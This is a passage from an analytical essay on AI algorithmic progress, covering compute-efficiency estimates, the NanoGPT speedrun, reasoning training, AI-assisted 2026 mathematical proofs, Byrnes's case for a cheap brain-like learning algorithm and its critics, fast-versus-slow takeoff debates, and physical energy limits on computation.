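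Dividing compute better between model size and training data produced another gain, which is small for small models and grows with scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, who called their model Chinchilla, found that model and dataset should grow equally, each becoming about 3.2 times as large for the same increase in compute.

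Gundlach and colleagues extended all of this to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Compute saved | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else included in the total | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360-fold** | **100%** |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Together, the gains come to about 3.5 orders of magnitude, of which the transformer accounts for about 2.5. Better data or many small inventions could fill the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the 22,000-fold figure.

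Algorithms may have saved much less at small scale. For a model trained with 1e16 FLOP, the saving may have been only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give.

The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest experiments used roughly 2e17 FLOP and the curves have to hold for almost five more orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way and kept the curves anchored at 1e16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain. The LSTM may also have done worse than it could, because researchers have spent far less time learning to scale LSTMs than transformers. I therefore trust the figure of 3,360 much less than the finding that a few inventions account for most of the gain.

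If the finding is right, some of what looked like progress in algorithms was growth in spending. Suppose nobody improves the algorithms after a certain date and developers just train larger transformers. Each new model would still look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues put this apparent progress at about 63% a year, but it is zero if the comparison is with an ordinary transformer.

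### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, documents progress in much more detail, but at small scale. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The target is roughly the performance of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Every record-setting run comes with its code.

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, analysed all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR's analyst graded the depth of each idea with help from an AI system. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or switching to a faster software library, sped up training about 21-fold, and deep ideas added a further speedup of about 1.5-fold. One record came from adopting a new library,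 which sped up training by 30%.

This result can be consistent with the finding that a few ideas dominate, because much of the speedrun's gain came from catching up with existing work. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, and adapted or newly invented ones for a little under fivefold. The contest also started with a transformer, so the largest improvement was already in place.

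A few of the new ideas were useful outside the contest. Muon, an optimiser that first appeared in the third record, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. Other tricks work only in small models. Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that gains were slightly larger at small sizes, and found no clear example of a contest idea whose benefit grows strongly with scale.

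*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. METR explains that this is an estimate of time on fixed hardware. It includes gains from number formats that chips process faster and from software that leaves them idle less often. Only the reduction in FLOP counts as algorithmic efficiency, and that was a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years.

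Gundlach estimates that the cost fell only about 75-fold, because he finds much smaller gains from faster software. A calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Willison (2026) quotes, is a rough check on this. Training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and in January 2026 Karpathy could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall, including the gains from better chips. Gundlach estimates that the price of a FLOP fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves about 60-fold for everything else. This is much closer to his 75 than to 700, although the two estimates aren't fully independent, since he also used Karpathy's results.

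The effort needed to set each new record in the contest seems to have stayed fairly stable, though METR had expected it to rise as easy ideas ran out. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400. An AI system's estimate based on the effort behind recent records was similar. At that rate, halving the training time again would take about 70 such steps and cost about $170,000 in labour. These findings rest on two interviews and an AI system's judgments, which are weak evidence.

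### What reasoning training added

All these measurements concern *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, some of the largest gains have come from work done after this stage.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Developers of such *reasoning models* start with a pre-trained model and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model generates many attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to make the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. It learns to try a method, detect a mistake and start again, which requires generating many more tokens per question.

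Gundlach and colleagues report a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that moving to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, argues that developers achieved this improvement using a fraction of total training compute, and that capability therefore depends less on compute than people had thought.

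This is the best recent example of a gain that took little compute to train. A measurement based on predicting Wikipedia articles would show almost none of it, because reasoning training does little to improve those predictions. But reasoning models take more compute to run. If one uses ten times as many tokens to do a job, the same chips can do a tenth as many such jobs at once. In a hardware overhang, a gain of this kind would produce fewer but better workers.

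Including this later training makes estimates of progress much higher, but less certain. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, looked at which models between 2023 and 2025 reached a given level of capability with the least training compute.

| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction in compute per year |
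|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach | Pre-training at 1e18 FLOP, 2012–2023 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at the compute of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | nearly 3-fold |
| Two estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues | All of training | 3.5-fold and 10-fold |
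| MIRI | All of training, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The top of this range probably overstates how quickly methods improve. A developer who is catching up can train a model on a stronger model's answers, and so benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. Companies have also published little about their training compute since 2024, so recent estimates rest partly on guesses. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, could only estimate that capability at a fixed training budget rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year on its scale.

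### A few large steps

Among the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested, only the transformer comes close to being an algorithmic shortcut. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of nearly 100 at 2017 compute levels, and by more since then. Reasoning training reduced it by a factor of about 10.

People who doubt that another large shortcut is coming can make a good case from this history. The step from the LSTM (1997) to the transformer (2017) took twenty years. In the nine years since, a much larger research field has not replaced the transformer. The full benefit of better algorithms also went to developers who kept buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if compute stops growing, progress in algorithms may slow substantially too. On this view, a small team with a clever idea and little hardware is unlikely to overtake everyone else.

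If progress comes in rare jumps, a smooth trend of threefold a year is a poor guide to any particular year. The next jump would also arrive when far more compute is available than in 2017. Suppose a new architecture's exponent exceeded the transformer's by the same ratio as the transformer's exceeds the LSTM's, but it outperformed the transformer only above 1e16 FLOP. In a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5e26 FLOP, it would do as well as a transformer trained with roughly 14,000 times as much compute. This illustration assumes that the curves hold for almost eleven orders of magnitude. But because training runs are already this large, there is little reason to expect a gradual change just because an algorithm pays off only at scale.

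It is less clear whether finding such an idea also takes scale. Gundlach and colleagues think it often might, because an invention that looks mediocre in a small test may never get a large one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued past innovations and found evidence against a strict version of this view. Half of them would have been possible under a limit as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. The MIT experiments are also evidence against it. Three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017, were enough to reveal the difference between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's, though the researchers already knew which architecture had won. I think a shortage of compute limits who can benefit from a new architecture more than who can discover one.

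Algorithms usually improve unevenly. Ho and colleagues cite Sherry and Thompson's survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, many of which had stagnated while others had improved enormously. For problems with a million inputs, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware. A family that hasn't improved for decades may have reached its limit, or people may just have stopped finding improvements.

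### A sixty-year-old method beaten

The *Fourier transform* was long a well-known example of an algorithm that seemed to have reached its limit. It converts a list of n measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of n frequencies. Computing the strength of each frequency separately takes about n² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which splits the list into halves, transforms each half, and combines the results. The list can be halved log₂ n times, and each round of combining takes about n operations, so the total is about n log₂ n.

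For six decades, nobody found a method that needed fundamentally fewer operations. Then, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform and multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The mathematician David Harvey writes in a note (October 2026) that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible for multiplication.

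On November 24 OpenAI claimed a further result on the Fourier transform. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) describes a computer-checked proof that the transform can be computed in about n times the square root of log n operations, but no fewer. The proof applies to linear circuits, a standard model that counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers.

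For a list of 2^30 numbers, or about a billion, log n is 30:

| Method | Formula | Operations, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Each frequency separately | n² | 1.2e18 |
| FFT (1965) | n log n | 3.2e10 |
| New method (2026) | n√(log n) | 5.9e9 |

The FFT saved a factor of about 36 million. The new method saves at most another √30, or about 5.5, before constant factors, which are the fixed multipliers that such formulas leave out. If the new method's multiplier is six times as large as the FFT's, it will be slower on this list. The saving grows so slowly with list length that reaching a factor of ten would require log n to be 100, and no computer could store 2^100 numbers. The count also ignores the time a chip spends moving data, which often matters more than the arithmetic.

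So sixty years without an improvement was poor evidence that the FFT was the best possible method, although little turned out to be left to save. We know how little only because the new proof also gives a minimum. Nobody has a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a language model.

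## Is there a simple, cheap algorithm for general intelligence?

Since nobody knows the least compute that learning requires, people who expect a large shortcut usually point to the human brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has made the fullest version of this argument, in an essay of June 2025 and in his earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He thinks language models will never be able to, say, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects a different kind of AI to manage it on very little hardware. His argument goes like this:

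1. Groups of people can do such things, so some learning algorithm can do them.
2. The algorithm is fairly simple, because a small genome specifies the whole brain.
3. It needs little compute, both to run and to train.
4. Researchers can find it, probably within 5 to 25 years.
5. Once it does anything impressive, very little work will separate it from AI far beyond human ability, so the change may come suddenly and from a small group.

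### What the brain proves

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the brain shows general intelligence is physically possible. Byrnes makes a stronger claim about the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and accounts for most of human intelligence. There are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program with human abilities, but the existing simulations have no practical use. Byrnes concludes that at least one very important learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

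Critics reply that AI researchers may already have found much of such an algorithm. The cortex seems to build a model of the world by predicting what comes next, and a transformer does something similar. If so, the abilities language models lack might come from other parts of the brain, such as those that set goals, and developers could add those abilities to existing models. Byrnes thinks researchers already know about those parts and use whatever helps.

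He also points to children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one, as deaf schoolchildren in Nicaragua did. A language model that had never seen any language would not do this. Experimenters have trained small networks from scratch to invent simple signals for one another, but these signals are far from a full language.

Even if the cortex does use an unknown algorithm, other algorithms might reach the same abilities, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Byrnes separately predicts that language models will never reach those abilities. He says he won't argue for this in the essay, and the mathematical results of 2026 have made it harder to defend.

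### How much fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters and so carrying two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. That has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. The brain has at least 1e14 synapses, more than 10,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome cannot list them one by one. Most of the detail in the brain's wiring must come from general rules of growth and from learning.

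That is a good argument against the view that human intelligence depends on an enormous amount of built-in knowledge, but a weaker argument that the algorithm is simple by a programmer's standards. The code that defines and trains a basic transformer is far smaller than one megabyte, so the genome has room for a recipe many hundreds of times as long. Some of the recipe may also lie outside the genes, in the cell machinery that reads them.

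Short recipes can also be hard to find. A random password of 20 letters and digits is short, but there are about 7e35 possibilities. If evolution settled a few thousand bits of the brain's design by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years, the result would fit easily in the genome but might still take a very large search to rediscover. Byrnes expects a small team to be able to work out the important settings with some trial and error. This is a judgement about how much error the design tolerates, and the size of the genome isn't evidence for or against it.

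### Humans and chimpanzees

Byrnes adds that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. The two lineages split roughly six or seven million years ago, and the human brain is about three times as large as the chimpanzee's. Yet only humans farm and build rockets. If such a small biological change made so much difference, perhaps a small change to an AI's algorithm could too.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, explains the gap without any new algorithm. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain that is about three times as large and learns for about three times as long before adulthood. Together with some tuning, this gives roughly ten times the training compute. That was enough for language, which let people pass on what they had learned. Cannell thinks this transition can happen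 only once.

The timing fits his explanation fairly well. Modern humans existed for a few hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and a person who grew up alone would not invent a rocket. Much of the visible gap between humans and chimpanzees appeared after the brain reached about its present size.

Paul Christiano instead replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build an economy, so there is no reason to expect it to have made steady progress in those abilities. Chimpanzees are bad at engineering partly because engineering never helped their ancestors survive. AI developers do try to make their systems useful at every stage. They should therefore pick up crude early versions of abilities that evolution would have ignored, and progress should look smoother than it did in evolution.

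This is a strong argument against inferring a sudden jump. But it also suggests that the human brain is poorly designed for science, which would leave more room for an algorithm that needs little compute. Christiano drew that conclusion himself in a 2018 interview quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He said that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess better than any human, and he found it conceivable that a brain designed for science could outcompete humans at it even if it were no smarter than a crow's. Byrnes checked the chess comparison and found it plausible. Such a program needs fewer than about 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

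Chess may be a misleading guide to general intelligence, though. Cannell points out that a very small network can predict everything that happens on a game board, so board games don't need most of a large brain's capacity. Nobody knows how much of that capacity laboratory research needs.

### From synapses to one graphics card

Byrnes's estimate of running costs starts with Carlsmith's method of counting signals, but takes lower values for each quantity:

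| Quantity | Carlsmith | Byrnes | Byrnes's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e14 | The higher figure treats all neurons like the cortex's large cells, which have unusually many synapses |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably near 0.1 | Most synapses belong to cells that fire slowly |
| FLOP per spike | 1 to 100 | 1 | The cell may do little more than simple AND and OR operations |
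| **FLOP/s, whole brain** | **1e13 to 1e17** | **1e13 to 1e14** | |

He takes the top of his range, 1e14 × 1 × 1 = 1e14 FLOP/s, as a very conservative upper bound. He expects to save a further factor of 100 by not simulating the brain's cells, which would lower the estimate to between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP/s.

When Byrnes wrote the post, the best graphics card for gaming was Nvidia's RTX 4090, which performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s. He therefore gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 is enough to run human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that one from 2033 is enough to run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. He defines "human-level" as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimates allow about three years of improvement after the basic method becomes widely known, and the first version could need much more hardware.

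He worries most that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of compute, and will make up for it with brute force, producing an AI that works but can't run on a gaming PC.

Memory may be a more serious problem than calculation. If each synapse stored one byte, the brain would hold 100 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than 4,000 RTX 4090s. Byrnes thinks most synapses store almost no separate information. He first estimated, by comparing part of the cortex with language models, that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 could read that much data 100 times a second.

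In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept his 75% figure, although 100 gigabytes of useful memories would need about four times the memory of the card he chose, an RTX 4090. Cannell had told him that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory requirements.

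Yudkowsky has gone much further. In a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he said he would not be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes of memory, and a typical home computer of 1995 had no more than that. Even Byrnes's original figure of 10 gigabytes is about 600 times as much. A computer can sometimes recompute a fact instead of storing it, but these machines were also slow. One critic noted that a few operations on each pixel of a live video would overwhelm a 286.

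### Training it from scratch

The number of people who could use such an AI depends on its running costs, and the number who could make one depends on its training costs. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new kind of AI would need a thousandth of the training compute of the language models of 2022. He had in mind GPT-4, which took about 2e25 FLOP, so his guess comes to about 2e22 FLOP.

Ten H100 chips at their peak 16-bit speed would perform that many operations in 23 days, and a small company can easily rent ten H100s. A single RTX 4090 would need more than seven years at the speed Byrnes quotes. His suggestion that one gaming card might be enough even for training therefore requires cutting the computation by more than the factor of 1,000.

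The guess is based on how people learn. By the time someone is a 20-year-old engineer, her brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it does in one year of work. Holden Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio for language models at several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for this difference of seven orders of magnitude, except that the algorithms are different.

One possible explanation, from Carl Shulman, is that a network as large as the brain might do best with millions of years of training, but people die long before that, so the brain had to evolve to learn in far less time. On this view the brain is undertrained for its size, and its low ratio doesn't indicate a better algorithm. Byrnes thinks this is probably part of the explanation but doubts that it is most of it. The factor of 1,000 is the least secure of his numbers, because it assumes that the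 brain's way of learning can be copied, and Byrnes doesn't know why that way of learning takes so little compute.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Yudkowsky argues that there must be room for improvement because biology is inefficient. After each spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across every stretch of its membrane. By his estimate, the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires for its computation. He also thinks the brain's software is less than 1% efficient.

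Cannell disputes both claims. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), he assumes that the brain handles 1e14 signals per second on 10 watts, or 1e-13 joules per signal. A brain a million times as efficient could use only about one electronvolt (1.6e-19 joules) per signal. Cannell thinks this is too little energy for any conventional computer to do a synapse's work reliably. Exotic designs might manage it, but he expects them to be huge, slow or extremely sensitive to noise.

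Byrnes doubts that we can infer much about computation from energy use. A long nerve fibre burns energy along its whole length while it carries a spike, but it only moves one bit from one place to another. A better wire could do the same job with much less energy.

The energy dispute has little bearing on whether there is a general intelligence algorithm that needs little compute. Data centres aren't limited to 10 watts, and as a commenter on Cannell's first post objected, a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and pay for the electricity. An algorithm that needed fewer operations would also help even if each operation already used the least energy physically possible.

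Cannell estimates that training human-level AI would take 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's guess but less than the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. So the two disagree more about whether a small group would have enough compute than about whether today's developers do.

### Evolution searched first

Cannell thinks the search for a much better algorithm is largely over. Brains evolved in many variations over hundreds of millions of years, and distantly related animals ended up with similar designs. AI researchers then rediscovered the same general solution, neural networks that learn by roughly weighing the evidence. Any design better by many orders of magnitude would have to be extremely hard to find, yet work for every kind of task and run well on chips built for today's methods.

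He supports this with the history of video games. Each new generation of hardware allowed new methods, and within a few years programmers had worked out what the machines could do. Even a very clever engineer is unlikely to make a modern game engine run on a 1977 Atari console.

The chess experiment suggests the opposite, since programmers took many years to write software that could have matched Kasparov while running on a 1994 desktop. Game developers may have reached the limit sooner because they could see their results on screen immediately, or they may have reached only the limit of the methods they knew.

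Evolution was also limited to biological materials. Byrnes thinks that the cerebellum, which contains about half of the brain's neurons, is mostly a workaround for how slowly nerves carry signals. Chips don't have that problem, and evolution didn't select for skill at advanced mathematics, so the best design for silicon might be one that evolution would not have favored.

The newer architectures RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba provide more direct evidence. They process text quite differently from a transformer but perform about as well at a given scale. Some people infer that the choice of architecture no longer matters much and that most further gains will come from scale, which seems right for designs of this general type. But these designs all learn to predict text by the same basic procedure, so they may share a limit that a different way of learning would not have.

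Researchers have also had little time to search with enough compute. A training run of 3e23 FLOP, about one human lifetime of brain activity on a mid-range estimate, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. Ten years earlier, almost nobody could have afforded one such run, let alone the dozens of failed runs that usually come before a success.

### Can elegant answers stay hidden?

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come much earlier are rare in profitable fields. In 2025 he compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found even though it would bring $1 million and lasting fame. He added that the proof might turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

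Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, published in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are below x, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than the square root of x. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. They had worked on it from October 6 to November 16, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

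The first version was inelegant, with about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was joking. The code contained a lot of unnecessary material. Within five days of the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines.

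| Version | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, November 20 | 17 million lines of code | Full proof |
| Sernau and colleagues, readable version | 300,000 lines of code | Full proof |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact version | 76,000 lines of code | Full proof |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's write-up | 1,155 pages | Detailed account, largely AI-written |
| Michael Rubinstein's account | 265 pages | Main ideas, with some steps still to be written out |
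| Olga Holtz's note, December 2 | 6 pages | Reduction to one inequality, which it leaves unproved |

Holtz's note shows that a page count can be misleading. She proves that if a certain weighted sum over primes always stays below a given limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because any exception to the hypothesis would make the sum exceed that limit. But the hard part is showing that the sum does stay below the limit, and for that the reader still needs the long proof.

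The central idea may be quite short. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Rubinstein's 15-step outline of the argument. The argument builds mathematical objects that must be both highly divisible and limited in size. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000. Balancing the two requirements eventually produces the square root in the hypothesis.

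The proof is partly new. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's letter about the proof, which calls it a descendant of an argument Sergei Stepanov used on a similar but easier problem. Stepanov's method relied on functions with repeated zeros, which have no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating them with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to X, the chain has about √X links.

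Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. He told Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that, at first glance, the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different" ideas. Alpöge was surprised by how much mathematics the full proof needed, though he expects others to simplify it greatly.

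So far, the Riemann hypothesis is a better example of experts badly misjudging how close an answer is than of everybody missing a simple one. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. About a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that it might take until 2050.

### Two shorter answers

The invariant subspace problem fits Byrnes's argument better. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In three dimensions, for example, a rotation is an operator that keeps its axis in place. The problem asks whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space similarly maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Mathematicians had worked on the infinite case for decades.

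On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a proof that the answer is no. An internal Claude model had constructed an operator that keeps no such part in place. CHIP's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that the construction joins larger and larger finite spaces together. Each uses operators that reduce everything to zero when applied enough times, and small disturbances link the stages so that they approach a single operator on the infinite space.

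The invariant subspace paper is only five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the proof through three separate proof checkers, and it passed all three. The audit also traced everything the proof relies on, down to the basic axioms, and counted 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items. Five pages are enough only for readers who already know a great deal of mathematics. A simple learning algorithm might likewise be simple only to someone who already had several ideas that nobody has today.

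In July, Alpöge and the model Claude Fable 5 had found an even shorter answer, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that fits in a single social media post. The conjecture, as Ott-Heinrich Keller stated it in 1939, is about rules made of polynomials, which are sums of powers such as x² + 3y. It says that if such a rule never squashes or folds space around any point, another polynomial rule can undo it. Several well-known mathematicians had published proofs of the conjecture, all of which contained mistakes. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the original two-dimensional version is still open.

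Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, was not impressed. A machine can check far more of the many possible polynomials than a person can. If that is how AI finds hidden answers, a large automated search may also find learning algorithms that decades of clever thought have missed.

These cases show that experts can miss a short answer for decades, but not that general intelligence has one. We remember the problems that turned out to have short answers, and we have no list of the problems that never will. The brain is more direct evidence, because it proves that some answer exists, though not necessarily a short one.

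Testing an idea is also far easier in mathematics than in machine learning. A computer can check a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture almost immediately. A new learning algorithm may need weeks of training before it's clear whether it works, and a disappointing result may just mean that one setting was wrong. An AI can therefore test far more formulas than learning algorithms in the same amount of time.

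All three results also came from AI backed by large companies. Byrnes expected language models to remain helpful tools, like search engines, and to play no major part in finding the next kind of AI. But a model that can suggest the decisive step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might well suggest a new learning algorithm. If it does, the discovery is more likely to happen at a company with a lot of AI than in somebody's basement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* warns that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. However, designing a learning algorithm is mostly mathematics and programming.

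### Would anyone see it coming?

Byrnes expects that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, between zero and 30 person-years of further work will take it far beyond human ability. That might take at most two years, and possibly no time if a single training run reaches both levels. AI 2027, a scenario in which progress is also very fast, allows millions of person-years for a comparable step.

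Byrnes's reason is that language models begin by imitating what people have written, which makes them useful quickly but doesn't obviously take them much further. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess without studying any human games. He thinks any obstacle that could stop such a system from surpassing people would also have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work.

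Christiano argues that before there is incredibly powerful AI, there will be AI that is merely very powerful, and that people will notice it and invest in it. Yudkowsky replies that this can be true and still give no useful warning. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started its chain reaction in Chicago, the reactor was almost ready but produced no useful power.

The two views predict different economic impacts for general AI before takeoff. In *paulfchristiano s shortform*, Christiano estimates that the impact before a fast takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million, roughly ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just short of what he expects on the slow view. This wide range makes the fast view hard to test. But AI's economic impact passed $10 million long ago, so a fast takeoff from a basement project could now happen only if someone started afresh with a different kind of AI.

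The history of the transformer favours Christiano's view. Its key component, attention, lets a network pick out the relevant parts of a text. Researchers were already using attention before 2017, combined with other parts that, as Byrnes himself mentions, later proved unnecessary. Even this weaker version of the idea was helpful. Developers today would probably use half of a brain-like algorithm in the same way, building it into a language model to improve its memory or its ability to learn on the job.

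That would give some warning, but perhaps not much. A new method that can do only what language models already do will attract little funding, and researchers might publish several promising papers that almost nobody reads. Byrnes's scenario requires every partial version of the algorithm to be nearly useless, even in combination with existing models. He gives reasons to expect this, but no past example from AI.

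### The search for a method that needs less data

People learn from far less data than language models do, which is the main reason to think that current methods lack something important. Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a person thinks at about 10 tokens per second, or about 10 billion tokens by age thirty. GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as much text, and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000 times as much. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of a teenager learning to drive, who needs about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its driverless cars.

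Several new laboratories are looking for better ways for AI to learn. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years since 2020 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an "age of research". He thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do. Yann LeCun, long Meta's leading AI scientist, left to start a company that builds models of the physical world instead of relying mainly on text. Flapping Airplanes, which launched in early 2026, aims to train models on much less data.

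Tom Davidson of Forethought expects such a method fairly soon after AI systems take over AI research, since people are proof that it is possible. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, told Transformer that automated researchers will probably be worst at finding new paradigms. He also thinks that AI research depends on skills nobody has written down, so developers would need months or years to collect data on them. The Riemann proof counts against Reed's first point, because Claude contributed ideas that Alpöge had not expected. It hardly affects his second, because a proof checker can verify a model's work without data from human experts.

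However, a method that needs less data may not need less compute. As Cannell points out, a developer can use the same compute to train a brain-sized model for one human lifetime or a model 100 times smaller on far more text. People may learn from so little data because their brains are so large. If so, the new laboratories could succeed and still need huge data centres. Their methods would be very useful in fields where data is scarce, but they wouldn't make AGI possible on a gaming PC.

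## Hard limits on intelligence, and how far away they are

Even if researchers find a learning method as good as the brain's, AI will eventually stop improving, because physics, mathematics and chaos limit every possible intelligence. Some writers argue that people are already close to these limits. The limits are mostly well established, but writers disagree about how far above human ability they lie.

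### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out how much heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 either way, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is

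E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins this comes to about 2.9e-21 joules, so one joule pays for roughly 3e20 erasures at most.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) turn this into a limit on arithmetic. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses about 8 bits. They allow for some intermediate steps and round up to 10 bit erasures per FLOP, so one joule is enough for at most 3e19 FLOP. Today's chips perform about 1e13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

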